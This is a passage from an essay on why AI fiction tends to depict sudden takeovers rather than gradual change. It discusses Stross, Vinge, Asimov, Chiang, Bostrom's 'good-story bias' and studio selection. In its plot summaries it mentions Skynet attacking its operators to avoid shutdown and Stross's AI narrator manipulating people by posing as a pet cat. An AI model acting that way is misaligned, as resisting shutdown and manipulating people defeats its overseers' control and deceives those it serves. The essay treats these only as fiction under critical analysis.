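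The wall doesn't explain why the change should be fast, since a society that took a century to build superintelligence would also end up with something no novelist could describe. *Accelerando* approaches the wall slowly and still reaches it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Stross, Charles* calls the book the fullest attempt yet in the genre to depict the Singularity's effect on human life. But while the shells of computers around the Sun are still far from complete, Stross's narrator explains that they do so much computation that no outsider can really know what is happening inside.

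Broderick (2012) raises the more radical possibility that such a change might leave no human history for fiction to portray. Novelists who want human characters therefore have to set most of the action before the change, or among people it has passed by.

### Scenes, and people to be in them

Most plots need a turning point and a few people whose lives depend on it. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it attacks to save itself. A screenwriter can set that in one room on one night. Hospitals adopting AI over thirty years might affect many more people than most wars do, but that change has no single turning point to build a plot around.

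A fast story also needs less invention. The *Accelerando* post points out that the writer of a slow story has to invent decades of politics and economics and work out how they affect each other. In a fast story, the world can stay as it is apart from one machine. Audiences in 1970 already knew what a president and a missile were, so the makers of *Colossus* only had to explain the computer.

The need for characters explains the speed of these stories less well than it seems to. It gives a writer reason to fit the change into a lifetime, but not into a week. Asimov, Stross and Chiang all kept readers interested in a few people while the change took longer. Asimov links his stories through Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist who looks back on her career as an old woman. Stross follows an inventor, his daughter and her son. Chiang's main character is a former zookeeper who trains digital creatures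 and grows attached to one of them over the years.

The three slower works leave out the time between events. *I, Robot* and *Accelerando* began as separate magazine stories, and Chiang's novella often skips a year or more between sections. The four fast works are two films, a short story and the opening of a long novel, where a writer has less reason to skip ahead. With only seven examples, this difference may be a coincidence. Films can also skip time, as *2001: A Space Odyssey* does when it crosses millions of years in a single cut.

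A better explanation is that gradual change doesn't fit into a single scene. In the last story of *I, Robot*, the Machines already run the world economy. Calvin and the world's leader discuss some small errors in production and realise how much control people have lost. Asimov never shows people losing it, because that happened between the stories. Stross puts much of his social change into short bulletins at the start of chapters, which report recessions, birth rates and the number of microprocessors like a news broadcast. The *Accelerando* post could summarise the book's future largely by copying these bulletins and cutting the plot.

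Chiang is the exception, because he builds scenes from the ordinary decline of a product. The company that made the creatures closes, their virtual world empties as users move to a newer one, and the remaining owners argue over how to pay to move their creatures there. These scenes work because readers care about particular creatures by then. But society hardly changes in Chiang's story, so he didn't face the problem that Asimov and Stross solved with conversations and bulletins. An author who wanted to use scenes to show the whole of a slow economic transformation by AI would have few examples to follow.

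### What makes a good story, and what gets filmed

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom suggested that stories also distort people's judgement of the future, an effect he called good-story bias. If people's sense of what is realistic comes partly from films and novels, they will overestimate the likelihood of futures that make good stories, because those futures feel familiar.

The futures that people underestimate because they are dull include some of the fastest ones, though. He asked when readers had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. He wrote that this may be much more likely than human heroes driving off an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch.

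The fast works above fit this idea well. Skynet takes 25 days to attack, but the survivors then fight its machines for more than thirty years. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, the AI destroys the researchers' base in the prologue, and the rest of the long novel follows the people trying to stop it. In both stories the disaster begins quickly enough to surprise people, but then leaves them time to fight back, which the plot needs if it is to have heroes.

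Editors and studios then choose which stories reach the public. Suppose screenwriters write 100 scripts about AI, 30 with sudden change and 70 with gradual change. If studios film 20% of the sudden ones and 2% of the gradual ones, they will make, on average, 6 sudden films and 1.4 gradual ones. Sudden change would then appear in about 81% of the films but only 30% of the scripts. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have compared rejected scripts with filmed ones.

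The studio that made the 2004 film *I, Robot* owned the rights to a famous slow story about AI but spent its money on a fast one. In Asimov's book, machines gradually take over the running of the economy and hardly anyone notices. In the film, set in 2035, a central computer leads an army of robots against the people of Chicago within days of a murder. The film is not evidence of what happens to a slow story when a studio adapts it, because it began as an unrelated script by Jeff Vintar, a murder mystery with robots, and the studio added Asimov's title and some of his characters later.

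Magazines seem to have been more open than film studios to stories about slow change. Stross recalls that the stories in *Accelerando* earned five nominations for the Hugo Award, one of the genre's main prizes, before he joined them into a novel. Printing an odd story costs a magazine little, while a studio needs millions of viewers to recover its costs. If that explains the difference, people who know AI mainly from films will see more stories of sudden change than people who read science fiction.

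Selection can also begin earlier, with who gets to tell stories. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* names technology companies, popular media and science fiction authors as the main storytellers about AI, and argues that they represent only particular groups and motives. Nurses or warehouse workers who watched AI change their jobs over ten years might tell slower stories than film studios do, but nobody has collected enough of their stories to check.

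### When the robots stand for something else

Some stories about AI are mainly about people. TU Wien's *Fictionalizing the Robot and Artificial Intelligence* describes a film whose hero learns to overcome his prejudice against household robots. The essay argues that such a film uses robots to represent underprivileged humans and does not make us think about future robots at all. Osawa and colleagues similarly found that most of the humanlike characters in their sample worked as metaphors for humans. They connect *R.U.R.*, the play that gave us the word "robot", with slavery and racial discrimination.

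Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, argues that reading AI fiction literally does damage. Heffernan treats Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* as the story of a company that keeps promising to turn fiction into science while the seas rise and cities flood. On this reading, the film warns about companies, and viewers who learn from it only that robots may one day have feelings miss that warning.

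When AI stands for something else, that thing may set the story's pace. A robot revolt that represents a slave revolt or a revolution will be sudden, because uprisings happen quickly. *Colossus* and *Terminator 2* are also about nuclear war. In both films people give the computer control of missiles that are already built and aimed, so the machine doesn't need to invent anything, and the catastrophe happens as fast as the missiles can fly. Chiang's creatures resemble children or pets, so his story takes years, as raising a child does.

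This explanation covers slow stories as well as fast ones. Its weakness is that a critic can choose the metaphor after reading the plot, and can nearly always find one that matches the story's pace. It also fits some works badly, such as Branwen's story, which he built from published machine learning research to help readers imagine how a hard takeoff could happen with known methods. Treating his AI as a symbol of oppressed workers would ignore most of what he wrote.

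The TU Wien essay goes too far in denying that a film about robot servants can make us think about robots. A story about slavery can also lead someone to wonder whether a machine could be wronged. But a viewer who takes the date or speed of the revolt from such a film is relying on the details its writer had least reason to get right.

### Writers who believe in it, and writers who don't

Some authors write fast stories because they expect fast change. Vinge is the clearest example because he argued for his view in nonfiction as well as in novels. In 2003 he still thought 2005 to 2030 was a reasonable range for when superhuman intelligence would arrive. The team behind AI 2027 also believed that change could happen about as fast as it does in their story.

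Readers can't infer an author's beliefs from a plot. Ramez Naam, who later criticised the most quoted charts of AI progress, writes novels with brain implants and uploaded minds. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he explained that people naturally assume he expects a singularity, perhaps in his lifetime. He did not expect one soon, and he thought a hard takeoff unlikely even if someone did build a powerful AI.

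Charles Stross wrote "Three arguments against the singularity" in 2011, partly because readers of his novel *Accelerando* kept writing to him assuming he believed in the singularity. He predicted that there would be no hard takeoff, slow takeoff or other explosive growth driven by AI, according to Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011). He expected machines to pay ever closer attention to people's needs. He argued that people want machines that can do human tasks, but that it is much less clear that they want machines with wishes of their own.

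The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Stross on Singularity* that Stross's essay was strong on emotion and weak on argument. He wrote that even if engineers build AI to be helpful and without human failings, we can infer little from that about when it will arrive, how quickly it will improve or how fast the economy will then grow. Hanson was right about this, because an obedient machine could still be very good at designing better obedient machines. Stross's point about motives therefore doesn't rebut Good's argument about speed.

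Stross's doubts were also less firm than the essay suggests. In a comment quoted under Hanson's post, he said he was not convinced that the Singularity wouldn't happen, just tired of fans who wanted to know exactly when they could upload their minds. According to HiLobrow's *HADRON AGE SF (42)*, he told an interviewer when *Accelerando* came out that people could take advanced nanotechnology for granted by the late 21st century, and that he saw no practical obstacle to connecting brains directly to computers. So he may have believed in more of the book's future while he was writing it than he did six years later.

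His recent comments are harsher. According to The Space Review, he called the Singularity a kind of "secular religion" for some people, in which AI takes the place of heaven. He said he worried less that AI would enslave people than that it would be used to take away their control over their own lives. Commenting on the *Accelerando* post on LessWrong, he called present-day AI a hype bubble and said he was fairly certain it would burst within months. Another reader asked him to restate this as a checkable prediction, such as a fall in chipmaker Nvidia's share price by a certain date.

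In the same discussion, he said the LessWrong post's writer had misread the novel. The post calls the book's future "reasonably nice", but most of humanity is dead by the eighth of its nine chapters. The narrator is Aineko, a superintelligent AI that has chosen to look like a robot cat because people are easier to manipulate when they think they are dealing with a pet. The human survivors in the last chapter are simulations that Aineko runs for its own purposes. The post's writer admitted to missing or forgetting this.

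That is an awkward mistake in a post that recommends the book as a way to get a feel for a world with advanced AI. The writer saw one advantage in using a novel, since Stross wasn't trying to promote a policy, but conceded that trying to tell a good story that humans could follow is a bias too. Stross would probably agree. In a November 2023 remark quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, he complained that billionaires had mistaken cyberpunk novels for a plan, and said that science fiction authors were "not futurists, we're entertainers".

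### What a fast plot says about real AI

If writers and studios prefer stories about sudden change whether or not AI will bring it, the number of such stories isn't evidence that AI will advance quickly, just as *Terminator* isn't evidence that AI is dangerous.

Screenwriters' preference for sudden change doesn't show that real change will be slow. Directors film battles more often than the years of training and transport that precede them, because battles are more exciting, but real armies do fight battles. The claim that AI will change the world slowly needs separate support, such as Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence that organisations take decades to change how they work.

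Bostrom advises people who suspect themselves of good-story bias to give more weight to dull futures and less to dramatic ones. The example below uses invented numbers to show this adjustment for someone who decides that films have made a dramatic struggle seem twice as likely as it should.

| Future | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks suddenly and people fight back | 50% | 33% |
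| AI changes society gradually | 40% | 53% |
| AI takes over before anyone can react | 10% | 13% |

The probability of gradual change rises the most, but the fastest of the three futures becomes more likely too, because it is also too dull to film. The total for the two sudden futures falls from 60% to about 47%. Nobody knows whether halving the probability of the dramatic future is the right correction, and the correction applies only to beliefs that came from stories. Someone who expects rapid change because of Good's argument about machines that design machines could hold that belief without ever having seen a film, and should test it by looking for flaws in the argument.

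A reader on LessWrong pointed out that in Charles Stross's *Accelerando*, machines have to take planets apart to build more computers before superintelligence can appear, while in Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, someone only has to run the right program. Another reader replied that Vinge's AI also needs a region of space where computers can be that powerful. Stross and Vinge could each decide what would hold their machines back, and so how fast the plot would move. These limits matter more for real AI, because the speed of progress depends on how much research has to wait for chips, experiments and people. Researchers have only begun to measure this.
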